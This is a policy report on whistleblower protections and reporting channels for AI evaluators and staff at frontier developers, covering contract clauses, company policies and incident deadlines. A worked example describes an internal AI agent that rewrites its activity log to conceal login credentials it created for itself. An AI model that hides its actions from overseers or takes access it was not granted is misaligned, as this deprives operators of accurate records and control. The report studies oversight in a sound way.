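Under a weak safe harbour, protection ends as soon as the evaluator leaves the agreed scope. A developer that disliked a report could then search months of logs for one out-of-scope query and threaten to sue over it. A strong safe harbour covers honest mistakes, provided the evaluator stops and promptly discloses them. It also covers reporting to every recipient named in the agreement, and it lists the acts that end protection, such as copying model weights or giving code to a competitor.

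A developer cannot promise immunity on behalf of a prosecutor or another company. If a test might reach another company's systems, the evaluator still needs that company's permission.

### Retaliation by the developer or the evaluation organisation

More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter in which evaluators call for protection from retaliation. A developer could nominally meet this demand by promising not to retaliate against evaluators who report in good faith. But because the developer does not employ them, it could argue that nothing it did counted as retaliation.

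A strong clause lists the things a developer might actually do:

- ask the evaluation organisation to replace the person who reported
- refuse to approve that person for later work
- slow down or narrow the team's access
- end other benefits, such as free computing or early access to models
- punish employees who spoke to the evaluator

The power to approve individual evaluators matters especially at OpenAI, which in many cases vets each member of a team, according to Mother Jones. The prospect of future work gives the company further leverage. OpenAI and Transluce have said only that they intend a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, and OpenAI's next monitoring assessment with METR depends on the two agreeing on its scope. If OpenAI dropped either plan after an awkward report, it would be very hard to show why. A strong clause would require written reasons for such a decision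 and let an independent arbitrator review them.

The evaluation organisation should make its own promise not to dismiss, demote or reassign anyone for reporting, and not to block a report. It may be tempted to do these things because one person's report could lead to all their colleagues losing access.

The two organisations sign the access agreement, so the evaluator may not be a party to it. The agreement should therefore state that individual evaluators can enforce these promises themselves. Otherwise, only the evaluator's organisation might be able to sue the developer, and it may be reluctant to do so if it wants to be invited back.

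The developer must still be able to remove someone who leaks code or harasses staff. It could do so immediately, but if that person had recently made a report, it would have to show the arbitrator its evidence within a few days.

### Named recipients and thresholds

A strong escalation clause names a post and a deputy at each level, including the outside recipient, and gives each a deadline for replying. It also defines the events that entitle an evaluator to go higher or skip a level, so that an evaluator who finds an urgent problem can act without first arguing about whether it is serious. If the agreement only requires evaluators to raise serious concerns with "the developer's leadership", the developer could decide who counts as leadership and which concerns are serious.

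The right to escalate also needs to outlast the assessment. Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks, so a concern raised in the fifth week might get its first written answer after the team has left. The evaluator should still be able to receive that answer and object to it.

As of early December 2026, the publicly reported terms of these agreements mostly concern access, confidentiality and publication. None appears to let an evaluator report suspected illegality to an outside body. The full contracts may contain such a clause, but an unpublished clause does little to help an employee decide whether to trust an evaluator.

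The gap may exist partly because of what the assessments are for. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes them as a way to confirm or add evidence to claims about safety capabilities and mitigations. Apollo's assessment, for example, tested four claims about whether OpenAI's models try to subvert their developers' intentions. An agreement organised around claims about a model would not obviously cover an evaluator's discovery that a manager had misled a regulator.

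### Private contact with staff

OpenAI draws up the list of employees Apollo may speak to freely, though Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive with anyone else.

Suppose an engineer who is not on the list believes that OpenAI gave California a misleading account of a test. She approaches an Apollo researcher at the office and says she has something to tell him. He can end the conversation or ask OpenAI for permission to continue it. If he asks, OpenAI will probably learn who she is before anyone outside the company has heard what she knows.

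OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not yet approved. That helps with ordinary research, but asking for a particular engineer would draw attention to her. Apollo could instead request access to a whole team, so that no one person stands out. Even an approved employee would take a risk by giving a confidential tip, because if the tip became known, a short list of approved people would leave few suspects.

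OpenAI says, in an announcement quoted by thezvi, that it consulted the assessors on its rules, which are meant to allow deep access while protecting secrets and keeping the assessments supervised and independent. According to Reuters, AI companies also worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, which is a reasonable concern. Charnock and colleagues expect staff to reveal sensitive or irrelevant information by accident, and an approved contact who knows the subject is less likely to waste an evaluator's time.

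Those reasons support controls on technical interviews, but they are much weaker as reasons for OpenAI to know about every warning. In a stronger agreement, the approved list would apply to technical interviews, but any employee could privately tell an evaluator about danger or lawbreaking. The evaluator would pass the concern to the named recipient rather than investigate it alone. Anthropic's terms for the six METR staff who joined in October are closer to this, since its employees may generally share information with them as they would with a colleague.

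A developer that insists on an approved list could still let evaluators give any employee the outside recipient's contact details without notifying anyone. The agreement should state that sharing these details does not count as a substantive conversation. Otherwise, an evaluator who wants to help the engineer would have to guess whether it does.

### Attestation of what staff said

Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo has independent proof. As reported, this rule restricts only publication, so it does not stop Apollo from passing a tip to someone in confidence, although the confidentiality terms might.

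To obtain an attestation, Apollo would have to tell OpenAI what it had heard. If only three people knew the fact, the request could expose the employee even if it didn't name them. The safer course is to use the tip as a lead and look for a record that proves the same point. But OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable, but Apollo may find it hard to tell whether the stated reason is the real one.

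Apollo's right to disclose a refusal puts some pressure on OpenAI, since repeated refusals would look bad. But the public still wouldn't know what the allegation was, even though OpenAI would.

A good argument for some form of attestation is that an employee's offhand remark may be wrong or out of date, and readers could mistake it for the company's official position. OpenAI told NPR that the process lets assessors get statements about things they learned informally. A useful version would let the evaluator publish an unconfirmed account, labelled as such, after giving the company a chance to correct it.

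METR's footnote on what OpenAI researchers had said about earlier message boards did roughly this. Under Apollo's terms, METR would have needed OpenAI's attestation or independent proof to publish that footnote.

A reporting channel needs an explicit exception to the attestation rule. The external committee should be able to hear what an employee said before anyone has confirmed it, because the committee's job is to find out whether it is true.

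### Custody of notes

An evaluator's notes may contain both a developer's trade secrets and the name of an employee who spoke in confidence. Under a weak clause, all notes stay on the developer's computers, and the developer may read them or delete them when the assessment ends. In the summer pilot, OpenAI required its devices to stay on site, which was a sensible way to protect code. If the evaluators had also used those devices to record a confidential tip, they would have had to trust OpenAI not to read it.

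A stronger agreement separates the two kinds of notes. Technical evidence stays on the developer's premises. The evaluation organisation keeps a short record of concerns on its own system, including who raised them and when, and the developer is not allowed to read it. The record should give the location of the evidence but not reproduce any secrets.

The evaluator also needs some assurance that the evidence will still exist when an investigator arrives. Charnock and colleagues mention escrow, in which a third party holds material and releases it under agreed conditions. Another option is to record a hash of each important file, which is a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. The evaluator could take the code off site without taking the file, and the committee could later check whether the developer had handed over the same version.

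Any report should suspend the developer's routine deletion of records until the committee closes the case. Otherwise, the developer could lawfully destroy the relevant logs on schedule while it considered its reply.

### Compelled disclosure

A court or regulator may order an evaluation organisation to hand over its records. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the organisation notify the developer if the law allows it, and ask for a protective order, which limits who can see the material. This is fair, because the developer should have a chance to protect genuine secrets.

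The weak version requires the evaluator to tell the developer about any request from an authority, even a phone call from an official with a question about a report the evaluator made in confidence. A strong clause requires notice only of binding orders, so the evaluator doesn't have to disclose informal contact from officials or contact that the evaluator started. It also lets the evaluator leave employees' names out of any notice.

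In a lawsuit such as California's against OpenAI, either side might seek an evaluation organisation's interview notes, and the company could then learn which employees had spoken. The agreement can forbid the developer to use legal proceedings to identify confidential sources, although a judge might not always enforce this term. Evaluators should therefore never promise employees absolute secrecy, but they can promise to write down as little as possible and to resist an order that would reveal a name.

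### Withdrawal of access after a report

Voluntary access usually depends on the developer's continuing consent. If the agreement lets either side end the work at any time for no stated reason, the developer can cancel the evaluators' badges the day they file a report, without answering it. The evaluators could then no longer examine the evidence.

A strong clause lets the developer suspend access in an emergency without stopping the evaluators' report. The developer must give written reasons to the external committee, preserve the evidence and let the committee's own specialist inspect it. The evaluators may finish writing up what they have already seen. They may also announce that their access ended early and whether a report was pending at the time, without revealing its contents.

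Charnock and colleagues discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block publication of an assessment's findings as long as the public learned of the assessment's purpose and dates. They think this might persuade more developers to take part, but it would also let them suppress adverse findings. If an agreement includes this clause, the clause should at least stop applying once an evaluator has filed a formal report. Otherwise a developer could use it to hide the evidence for an allegation.

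The strong version can't force an unwilling company to help. It mainly makes expelling the evaluators less useful, since the investigation would continue and the public would know that something had gone wrong.

### Who controls the published text

Evaluators' control over their own reports has varied. In June 2026, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of METR's post on the model GPT-5.6 Sol because METR had received sensitive information. Tom's Guide reported that Anthropic could review and edit a later summary on Claude Opus 5.5, but that METR approved the final version.

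In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Yet two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October.

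Anthropic replied that Reuters' description did not fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

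Redaction is narrower than approval, but it can still seriously weaken a report. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence behind a conclusion, which could leave readers unable to check it. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what developers consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk. Developers and evaluators will therefore disagree over what to redact even when both act honestly.

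SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, follows a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of which it is a member. Developers can mark confidential business information for redaction but cannot hide a poor result. SecureBio states whether redactions materially affect its conclusions. An access agreement could adopt the same rules, set a deadline for the developer's redaction requests and send any dispute to a technical expert both sides accept.

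Informal influence is harder to control. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's comments. They said the report omitted nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they disclosed. Comments like these often improve a report, but it is hard to write a contract that allows helpful suggestions and rules out pressure on an evaluator who hopes to return. Publishing the developer's comments alongside the report, with secrets removed, would let readers judge how the comments influenced it.

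### Who pays the evaluator

Anthropic's choice of Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, raises the most serious questions about money. The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions, as Charnock and colleagues summarise them, require evaluators to avoid significant commercial ties with the developer and any payment that depends on the result. Anthropic's direct payments to Accenture might be acceptable, but the two companies also have a joint business group, part of a partnership announced in December 2025, and it is hard to see how that satisfies the condition on commercial ties.

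If Anthropic treats Faculty as a new evaluator, Anthropic may also have a right to approve Faculty's reports. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that "independence and transparency are critical", and Anthropic has said the details of access and reporting are still under discussion. A large firm also has an advantage, since Accenture could survive losing Anthropic's business more easily than a small nonprofit could survive losing access to a major developer. But if a Faculty employee uncovered a false statement, two companies would have a reason to keep it quiet, so the evaluation organisation's own promise not to retaliate would matter more there than almost anywhere else.

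Other evaluators have different ties to AI companies. METR takes no fees, though it accepts free computing. SecureBio sometimes asks for-profit companies to cover its costs, discloses whether it took money and never accepts funding that depends on its results. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. thezvi thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* confirms that the assessment is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

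According to *About Apollo*, Apollo Research became a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and sells Watcher, a tool that monitors AI agents. Apollo's published norms bar people from evaluating any organisation in which they have a financial interest. This rule covers an individual's shares, but not the possibility that a developer Apollo assesses might also become a customer. An access agreement should require the evaluator to disclose any commercial dealings with the developer and tell the external committee when they change.

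Some measures to protect secrets could make evaluators more dependent on their hosts. Reuters reported that the companies had discussed stopping anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would reduce the risk of leaks, but an evaluator with only one possible host has more to lose by upsetting it. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators between assessments and making them wait before taking a job with a developer they assessed or one of its competitors. Both rules have precedents in banking and nuclear power, but they would be hard to apply because few people are qualified.

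A common fund would address the problem more directly. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that such a fund, not the companies, select and pay assessors. Under the proposal, each top company would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million, similar to what large US companies pay for financial audits. The fund could make the clauses in this section a condition of its grants, so that evaluation organisations would not each have to win them alone. Evaluators would need those clauses even if the developer no longer paid them, because the developer would still control the building and the computers.

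## Receiving and investigating a report

To handle reports from employees and evaluators, an external committee needs at least an intake officer to read every report the day it arrives, a case lead to run the inquiry, and a technical specialist to interpret an agent's logs. The committee's members make the decisions. A developer's internal channel involves the same jobs, but the people doing them work for the company.

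### From intake to preserving the evidence

The intake officer records the time of arrival, assigns a case number and asks what happened, on which system, when, and where the evidence is, if the report doesn't say. She should also ask who else knows, because the answer affects how easily others could identify the reporter. The usual mistake is to turn away a report that fits no category, as Microsoft's security team did with Shane Jones. The officer should be able to redirect a report but not to close it alone.

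The person who receives a report should acknowledge it within one working day, or within hours if a legal deadline is running. The acknowledgement should give the date of the next message and remind the reporter that they can go to a public authority at any time. An automatic receipt is not enough, because it can be sent before anyone has read the report.

Before anyone else sees the report, the officer checks for conflicts of interest by comparing the people and teams in it with a register of the committee members' past employers, shareholdings and close ties. The officer then leaves out any member with a connection. This check can easily overlook people the reporter doesn't name. For example, a report about a false statement to a regulator may name an engineer when the lawyer who drafted the statement has the most to lose.

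The case lead and the specialist then decide how fast to move. They should identify the dates of the next possible harm and the next legal deadline, and work backwards from the earlier one. A report's tone is a poor guide to its urgency, because a calm note about a logging setting may be more urgent than an angry letter about the company's culture.

To preserve evidence, the case lead asks the developer's lawyers and an uninvolved director in writing to suspend routine deletion. This request also warns the people under suspicion. A developer's security staff can avoid that problem by copying the records first, but an external committee usually can't, so it depends on what the evaluator recorded at the time, such as file locations and hashes. The request should cover a broad class of records, because asking for one file may reveal who reported it.

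### Investigation and decision

Before collecting answers, the case lead should write down the question, such as whether the company knew about an incident when it told a regulator there had been none. The specialist reads the records first. Interviews then start with people who saw the event and end with those who may be responsible. Those who may be responsible must get a chance to respond before anyone decides the case.

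An investigation can go wrong if the specialist relies on the suspected team to explain its own logs. It can also turn into an effort to identify the reporter. The rules should forbid this and treat any such attempt as misconduct in itself.

The members then decide whether the evidence supports the report, and put their decision and reasons in writing. They should treat "we could not tell" as a separate finding from "this did not happen", particularly when the developer has withheld records. If the evidence supports the report, they should also state what the developer needs to do and by when.

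### Reply, escalation and closure

The case lead tells the reporter what the committee examined, what it found and what the developer has agreed to change. The case lead can leave out trade secrets and disciplinary action against individuals. The reporter should have a week or two to object before the case closes, because they may know of a record that the investigator missed.

Escalation can happen at any earlier step if the developer misses a deadline or the danger grows. The case lead should tell the reporter about the escalation and send the next recipient the evidence as well as a summary. Otherwise the recipient may start the investigation over while the problem continues.

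A case should close only after the specialist has confirmed that the fix works, not when the developer promises one. Someone then has to check on the reporter. A single check after a month would miss a poor annual review or a smaller equity grant, so it makes sense to check again after six months and after a year. ASIC (2025), Australia's corporate regulator, found that 14% of the companies it reviewed had not made anyone responsible for protecting whistleblowers from harm.

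### How anonymity works in practice

Many reporters will not give a name. Safecall (2026), which runs whistleblowing hotlines, puts the anonymous share of reports at 56%.

On a typical web platform, the reporter submits her report without giving a name or email address and receives a case number and a password. She can log in later to read and answer the investigator's questions. The two can correspond for months without the investigator learning who she is, provided she keeps logging in, so the investigator should say in each message when to check for the next one.

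In confidential reporting, someone knows the reporter's name and keeps it from everyone else. The intake officer or an outside lawyer can keep the name in a separate file, while the case lead works only from the case number. Whoever holds the name should release it only with the reporter's consent or under a binding legal order.

With either method, the content of a report can still reveal who made it. Suppose six people know that an agent altered its own log, and only two of them opened the file in the week before the report. Anyone who can search the access records can quickly narrow the search to those two. Evaluators are especially exposed. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, suggest that developers track the files outside reviewers read, to guard against leaks. This is sensible security, but the same records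 can identify an evaluator who makes a report. Document properties, print records and distinctive phrasing can too.

The case lead can reduce the risk of exposing the reporter by requesting a month of records from several teams, interviewing everyone on a shift, and paraphrasing the report instead of forwarding it. During an inquiry, the developer should require its security staff to get a second person's approval before searching access logs, and should record each search. If only two people knew the reported information, these measures won't help much, and the case lead should warn the reporter before taking a step that might expose her.

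Anonymity also makes retaliation harder to prove in court. The employee has to connect the punishment to her report, and a manager can answer that he never knew who made it. An anonymous reporter may therefore want to leave dated proof of authorship with a lawyer.

### OpenAI's policy

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (12 January 2026) divides reports into misconduct and AI safety concerns, which it treats very differently. Misconduct is a breach of law, regulation or company policy, or a workplace health and safety risk. An AI safety concern is any good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society.

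OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. It then checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the case, typically to Compliance, Employee Relations, Security Legal or Security. The investigator gathers documents, interviews people, decides whether there was a violation and discusses the findings with HR and others who need to know. The reporter should get an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. For some kinds of case, OpenAI may contact the reporter again 30 to 45 days after closure to ask about retaliation. The examples it gives of such cases include harassment and discrimination but not AI safety.

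OpenAI gives AI safety concerns a review that it says is "not considered a formal investigation in nature". Compliance and subject experts ask whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The experts may conclude that this is the case, or take the matter to senior leaders, the company's Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI promises to tell the person who raised the concern when the review ends, but sets no deadline for it.

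The second track makes sense because researchers often disagree in good faith about risk, and a formal inquiry into each dispute would be slow and unpleasant. But OpenAI lists "noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework", its safety framework, as an AI safety concern, and SB 53 makes such a breach unlawful for a large developer, so the same event would also be misconduct. A reporter who wants an investigation should therefore describe a framework breach as a suspected violation of SB 53. If she is a covered employee, that law also entitles her to monthly updates, which is more than the policy provides on either track.

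Anyone can report anonymously at any hour through the Integrity Line, which OpenAI (2026) says it introduced in April 2024. OpenAI says it cannot see metadata that would identify an anonymous reporter. Compliance manages the line, which partly answers the earlier criticism that reports went through the legal team, but Legal still handles some cases and the policy does not state whom Compliance answers to. The process is weaker at the end of a misconduct case, when the investigator reports to "the appropriate manager for alignment on outcome". The conflict check at the start achieves little if that manager is responsible for the team at fault.

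OpenAI's policy probably covers evaluators, at least in part. It applies to employees, interns, the "extended workforce" and "anyone else providing services to OpenAI". Goodfire easily fits that wording because its assessment mainly serves OpenAI's researchers. METR takes no fee and arguably serves the public instead, so its agreement should name its staff as covered. Under the policy, members of the extended workforce should report first to their own employer, except in emergencies or when OpenAI employees are involved. An evaluator who suspects OpenAI staff of misleading a regulator can therefore skip that step.

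OpenAI also tells everyone covered by its policy that they may report to an outside authority, such as the California attorney general's hotline, without notifying the company. All its examples of outside authorities are public bodies, and the policy classes unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. Someone who wrote to a private external committee could therefore be investigated for doing so, unless OpenAI added the committee to the policy.

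For the EU, an appendix to OpenAI's policy extends its protection to everyone the Whistleblower Directive covers. In the appendix, OpenAI also promises not to reveal a reporter's identity, or details that would give it away, without explicit consent unless the law requires disclosure. OpenAI makes a looser promise to staff elsewhere, which is to share names only with those who need to know.

### Anthropic's policy

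Anthropic's published policy is narrower. It covers suspected noncompliance with the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Anthropic said that other policies, which were not public at the time, covered other misconduct and breaches of law.

At Anthropic, reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was Jared Kaplan in December 2025. People can report anonymously through a system run by NAVEX, a compliance software company. Reports about the officer go to the company's president instead. The officer has a conflict of interest because he helps run the policy that the reporter believes the company has broken. Sending the report to the president removes that conflict only if the reporter recognises it and the president had no part in the decision being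 reported.

Anthropic wrote the policy for its employees and board members. AIWI thought it also seemed to cover research partners and evaluation organisations, but could not establish how far that coverage extended. METR and Accenture should have their agreements state that the policy covers them rather than rely on AIWI's reading.

In July 2026, Anthropic gave a broader public summary of its arrangements, with three channels for AI safety concerns:

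- an emergency system for incidents that involve potentially harmful uses of its services
- a general forum for suggesting safety improvements
- an anonymous channel for potential violations of its commitments under the Responsible Scaling Policy

In the summary, Anthropic promises employees confidentiality and protection from retaliation but gives no deadlines for replies and does not name an investigator. The summary also leaves unclear how staff can anonymously report breaches of the Frontier Compliance Framework, the separate document Anthropic uses to comply with SB 53. The law requires an anonymous process that covers these breaches, but the anonymous channel in the summary covers only the voluntary policy. Anthropic may accept both kinds of report there or have another route for staff, but a reporter should not have to work out which document a team has breached before choosing a form.

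The underlying commitments also change often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, after a major revision in February, so whoever handles a report has to find the version that applied at the time of the reported events.

### How many reports to expect

No developer appears to publish the number of reports it receives, but figures from other industries give a rough idea. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. The median organisation received 1.65 reports per 100 employees and substantiated 44% of them.

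The table applies those figures to two example developers. The expected number of substantiated reports is headcount multiplied by the reporting rate and then by 0.44.

| Reports per 100 employees | 1,000 staff: reports (substantiated) | 5,000 staff: reports (substantiated) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 (bottom of the middle half) | 7 (3) | 36 (16) |
| 1.06 (median where organisations count only web and hotline reports) | 11 (5) | 53 (23) |
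| 1.65 (overall median) | 17 (7) | 83 (36) |
| 2.36 (median where organisations count every source) | 24 (10) | 118 (52) |
| 4.36 (top of the middle half) | 44 (19) | 218 (96) |

The estimate therefore varies about sixfold with the reporting rate, even among fairly ordinary organisations. Across all the organisations, the substantiation rate ranged from 16% for retaliation complaints to 83% for imminent threats. At the median reporting rate, the larger developer would therefore have between 13 and nearly 70 substantiated reports.

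Most of these cases would not concern AI. At organisations with reporting rates near the median, more than half of reports concern workplace conduct, such as harassment or incivility. If one in ten reports at the larger developer concerned AI safety or related lawbreaking, which is only a guess, it would receive about eight such reports a year.

The number of reports reaching a committee shared by all the frontier developers would depend on their total staff. thezvi quotes Jasmine Wang's guess that the 1,386 people who signed the July 2026 open letter were 8 to 10 percent of that total. This implies roughly 14,000 to 17,000 employees and, at the median rate, 230 to 290 reports a year. Again assuming that one report in ten is relevant, the committee would receive about one relevant report a fortnight. A small permanent staff could handle that, though not if several arrived after the same incident.

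These estimates could easily be wrong. NAVEX's data come from its own customers, whose two largest industries are retail and health care. The data also exclude organisations that received fewer than ten reports, so a company of 500 people appears only if it received at least 2 reports per 100 people. This raises the figures for small organisations. ASIC also found large differences between companies in reporting rates, substantiation and the length of investigations, so the wide spread is probably real.

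Time is the other constraint. The median case in NAVEX's data took 28 days to close, up from 21 the year before. At that speed, a developer with 83 reports a year would have about six open at once. Cases that require reconstructing an agent's actions from logs will probably take longer.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Some reports cannot wait 28 days, because the developer has a legal deadline. New York uses the definition of a "critical safety incident" in California's SB 53, so in both states a model's deception of its developer can count as one even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

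| Rules | Deadline | When the time starts |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days | When the developer discovers the incident |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | When the developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one did |
| EU *Code of Practice* | 2 days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | When the developer becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident |

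Both states also require a developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if it discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

When a reporting period starts may matter more than how long it lasts. SB 53, as the California Legislature passed it, does not define discovery, so a company might argue that it discovered nothing until a senior lawyer had reviewed the facts. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* makes that argument harder, because facts that support a reasonable belief start the 72 hours even if nobody has made a formal determination. A credible report from an evaluator could supply those facts.

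Both laws let a developer amend a report when it learns more, so it has little excuse to delay reporting until an investigation is complete. They also let members of the public report an incident to the same state office. An evaluator could usually fill in the form without revealing a trade secret. It covers the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. The offices must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's, so an outsider's report is not a full substitute for the company's own.

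Kodama and Chen explain that under the EU code, a company must also send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves an incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

### An omitted incident, day by day

Suppose a large developer operates in California and New York in February 2027. Its agreement with an evaluation organisation names an external committee, and an embedded evaluator is checking the risk summaries the company sends to the two states.

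At 10 a.m. on Monday 1 February, an on-call engineer finds that an internal agent has rewritten its activity log to hide that it had created login credentials for itself. She cancels the credentials and records the event. Nobody had been testing the agent for deception. If her findings support a reasonable belief that this was a critical safety incident, New York's deadline for reporting it is 10 a.m. on Thursday 4 February and California's is Tuesday 16 February.

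On Friday 5 February, the company sends both states a summary saying that no agent evaded its monitoring during the period. It has not filed an incident report.

On the morning of Tuesday 9 February, the evaluator finds the engineer's record. She does not go to the company's head of compliance first, because the head of compliance approved the summary. At 2 p.m. she reports to the external committee and to the chair of the board's safety committee, giving them the log's location and hash but not a copy.

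The external committee's intake officer replies within the hour. One member, who once advised the company on monitoring, steps aside. The specialist asks whether the credentials still work, because an agent that could still reach systems such as a hospital's might trigger the 24-hour rule. According to the record, they don't. The company deletes agent logs after 14 days, so that afternoon the case lead asks the company's lawyers to keep all agent logs and on-call records since late January.

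**Wednesday 10 February.** The specialist reads the logs at the company's offices and confirms that the agent concealed what it had done. The case lead interviews all five people who were on call that week, so that the engineer does not stand out. One remembers a manager deciding to leave the event out until the team understood it better. The case lead asks the company to explain the omission by noon the next day.

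**Thursday 11 February.** The company replies that it had no duty to file because the agent's attempt was clumsy and did not show a materially greater catastrophic risk. That might be correct, and the committee has neither the time nor the authority to settle it. The committee can still decide that a reasonable person could believe the incident qualified, and that the summary was misleading because it left the incident out. It asks the company to correct the summary and file an incident report with both states by noon on Friday. The company can state in the report that it disputes the classification. Filing would do the company little harm, because both states exempt these reports from their public records laws.

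**Friday 12 February.** New York's 72-hour deadline expires at 2 p.m., even if the company argues that it learned the relevant facts only from the evaluator. If the company has filed by noon, the committee checks the filings, tells the evaluator and keeps the case open to find out why the manager left the event out. A late filing does not undo a missed deadline, but both laws tie the penalty to the severity of the violation, and a prompt correction should help reduce it.

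If the company has refused, or asks for more time, the committee should write that afternoon to California's attorney general, who can sue over a false statement or a missing report, and to the incident offices in both states. Monday is a public holiday, so if the committee waited for another internal meeting, the regulators would hear nothing until the day of California's deadline. If the committee hesitates, the evaluator should go to the authorities herself.

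The company's ordinary procedure would have been much too slow. Under the timetable in OpenAI's policy, for example, an acknowledgement could arrive on 11 February and the first promised update on 11 March, more than three weeks after California's deadline.

How long the evaluator should give the company depends on when she finds the omission. If she had found it on 15 February, she should have told the authorities and the company on the same day. If both deadlines had already passed, she could reasonably give the company a day or two to file late, unless she had evidence that its leaders had deliberately hidden the incident. An imminent danger to life would justify calling the authorities first.

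Kodama and Chen advise staff to consult a lawyer before disclosing anything, inside or outside the company. On this timetable, the evaluator would need to call a lawyer on Tuesday morning, so her organisation should have found her one before the assessment began.

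## Checking whether the channel works

A year without any reports about AI safety may reflect good conduct or fear, and in a small company the count isn't enough to tell which. At NAVEX's median reporting rate, if one report in ten concerned AI, a company of 1,000 people would receive fewer than two such reports a year on average. It would then have a year with none about once every five or six years by chance alone, even if staff trusted the channel. In a company of 5,000, chance would be an unlikely explanation for a year with none.

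A large number of reports is also ambiguous. AIWI's *AI Companies* cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies. In that study, companies with more reports tended to face fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. This is a correlation, and well-run companies may just be better at getting people to speak up. Still, if reports double after a developer opens a new channel, it has no reason to assume that conduct has got worse.

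### Measures that reveal more than a count

The most direct way to find out whether staff are withholding concerns is to ask them, in an anonymous survey, whether they saw something worrying in the past year and did not report it. The same survey can ask whether they could find the channel and whether they would use it to report a senior manager. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), good practice includes a survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. A company-wide figure of 70% could hide a team in which nobody feels able to raise concerns, so the results need breaking down by department, except where a group is too small to stay anonymous. A low response rate is also a warning, since people who are afraid to report concerns may not trust the survey either.

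Time to first reply is easy to measure but can be gamed. Microsoft closed Shane Jones's case the day he reported, which would count as a fast reply. A better measure is the time from the report's arrival until someone who has read it sends a relevant question or a decision, and the slowest cases matter as much as the median.

A low share of substantiated reports may mean weak reports or weak investigations, and a high share may mean that only people with proof dare to come forward. The share also varies widely by chance when there are few cases. If a developer handles eight AI cases a year and the true rate is NAVEX's median of 44%, chance alone could easily produce anywhere from one to six substantiated cases. An outside reviewer would learn more by reading a sample of closed files and checking whether the investigator looked at the obvious records.

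Retaliation complaints undercount retaliation, because someone who has been punished once may prefer to leave quietly. AIWI suggests also tracking what share of reporters have left the company. An even better check would compare reporters' pay, performance reviews and departures in the year after they report with those of colleagues at the same level. This works only for reporters whose names someone knows, and that person would have to make the comparison.

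A developer can also test the channel by sending fictional reports through it. With one director's approval, an outside auditor could write three: a safety concern that fits no category, a complaint about the head of the team that receives reports, and an anonymous tip that makes sense only after a follow-up question. The auditor would record who opened each report, whether the team's head could see the complaint, how long a useful reply took, and whether anyone asked the follow-up question. The test should stop before anyone interviews staff or shuts down a system, and the auditor should never send a fictional report to a regulator.

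Such tests should be rare, or staff will start to suspect that real reports are drills. They are also limited, because a channel could handle invented reports perfectly and still fail when a real one threatens a product launch.

With eight AI cases a year, a published table of cases by topic and outcome could identify a reporter to her manager. Developers could instead publish totals over two or three years and show the detailed figures to an external committee in confidence.

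### What 30 earlier cases suggest

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) looked at what led people to report and what held them back. They wrote it to help governments design an office that receives reports from across the AI industry, but much of it also applies to a committee.

They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a group that supports whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. For each case, they spent 90 to 180 minutes reading interviews and news reports and filled in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing, how the person reported it and the apparent motives. They left points open when the sources did not settle them, so many of the results are ranges.

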